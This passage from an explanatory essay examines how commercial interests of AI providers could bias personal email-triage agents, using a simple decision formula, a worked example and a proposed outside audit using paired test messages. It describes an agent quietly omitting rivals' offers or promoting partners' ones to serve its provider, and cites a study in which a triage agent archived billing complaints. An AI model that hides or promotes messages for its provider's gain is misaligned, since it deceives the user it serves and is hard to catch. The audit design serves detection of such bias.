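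Each provider has commercial interests that could affect how its agent handles an inbox. Meta earns nearly all of its revenue from advertising. When it launched Muse, it promised to keep conversations away from advertising, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*. That promise helps protect people's information, but it doesn't settle how the agent should treat an email from a shop that advertises with Meta. Google also sells advertising, and it runs the mailbox as well as the agent. OpenAI serves sellers as well as buyers, since its help index includes articles on setting up a business in ChatGPT and making products easy to find there.

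A small commercial interest could change what an agent raises without making it obviously biased. An agent that serves only its user should raise a message if

*p* × *c* > *d*

where *p* is the chance that the message matters, *c* the cost of missing it and *d* the cost of a false alarm. If the provider also gains or loses something when the user sees the message, the rule becomes

*p* × *c* + *b* > *d*

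where *b* is the weight given to the provider's interest, in the same units.

Suppose the consultant loses ten minutes when the agent misses an email that matters and half a minute when it shows her one that doesn't. An email about a furniture sale has a 1% chance of mattering to her, so showing it is worth 0.1 minutes. That is less than the half minute she would lose to a false alarm, so the agent should leave it out. If the shop pays the provider a commission, and the agent gives that a weight of 0.5, the total rises to 0.6 and the sale appears in her brief. An email about a cheaper rival to a service that the provider sells has an 8% chance of mattering, so it is worth 0.8 minutes and belongs in the brief. If the agent gives the provider's lost business a weight of −0.4, the total falls to 0.4 and the agent leaves the email out.

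She would be annoyed to see the furniture sale but wouldn't notice the missing offer. Even if she found the offer later, its omission would look like an ordinary misjudgment of a borderline message. A provider that wanted to keep its users' trust would therefore be safer hiding messages than promoting them. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, a triage agent archived billing complaints after its testers gave it a reason to. This shows that a language model can behave this way, but not that any of the four companies' agents does.

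Charging a subscription removes some of these motives but adds another, because reading mail costs the provider money. A company could save money by checking inboxes less often or by using a cheaper model for the first pass, and users would have trouble noticing the additional messages it missed. Duet also shares its usage limits with the rest of Claude, so a subscriber who asks for more thorough checking may have less left for other work.

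A single user can't tell bias from ordinary error, but an outside organisation could test for it, much as Mozilla tested YouTube's buttons. It could send test accounts pairs of messages that were identical except for the company named, then count how often the agent mentioned each. If an agent mentioned 50% of the offers from its provider's partners and 40% of the matching offers from rivals, a test with about 390 messages of each kind would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test accounts would need believable histories, because an agent that learns what matters to its user may treat an empty account differently from a real one.
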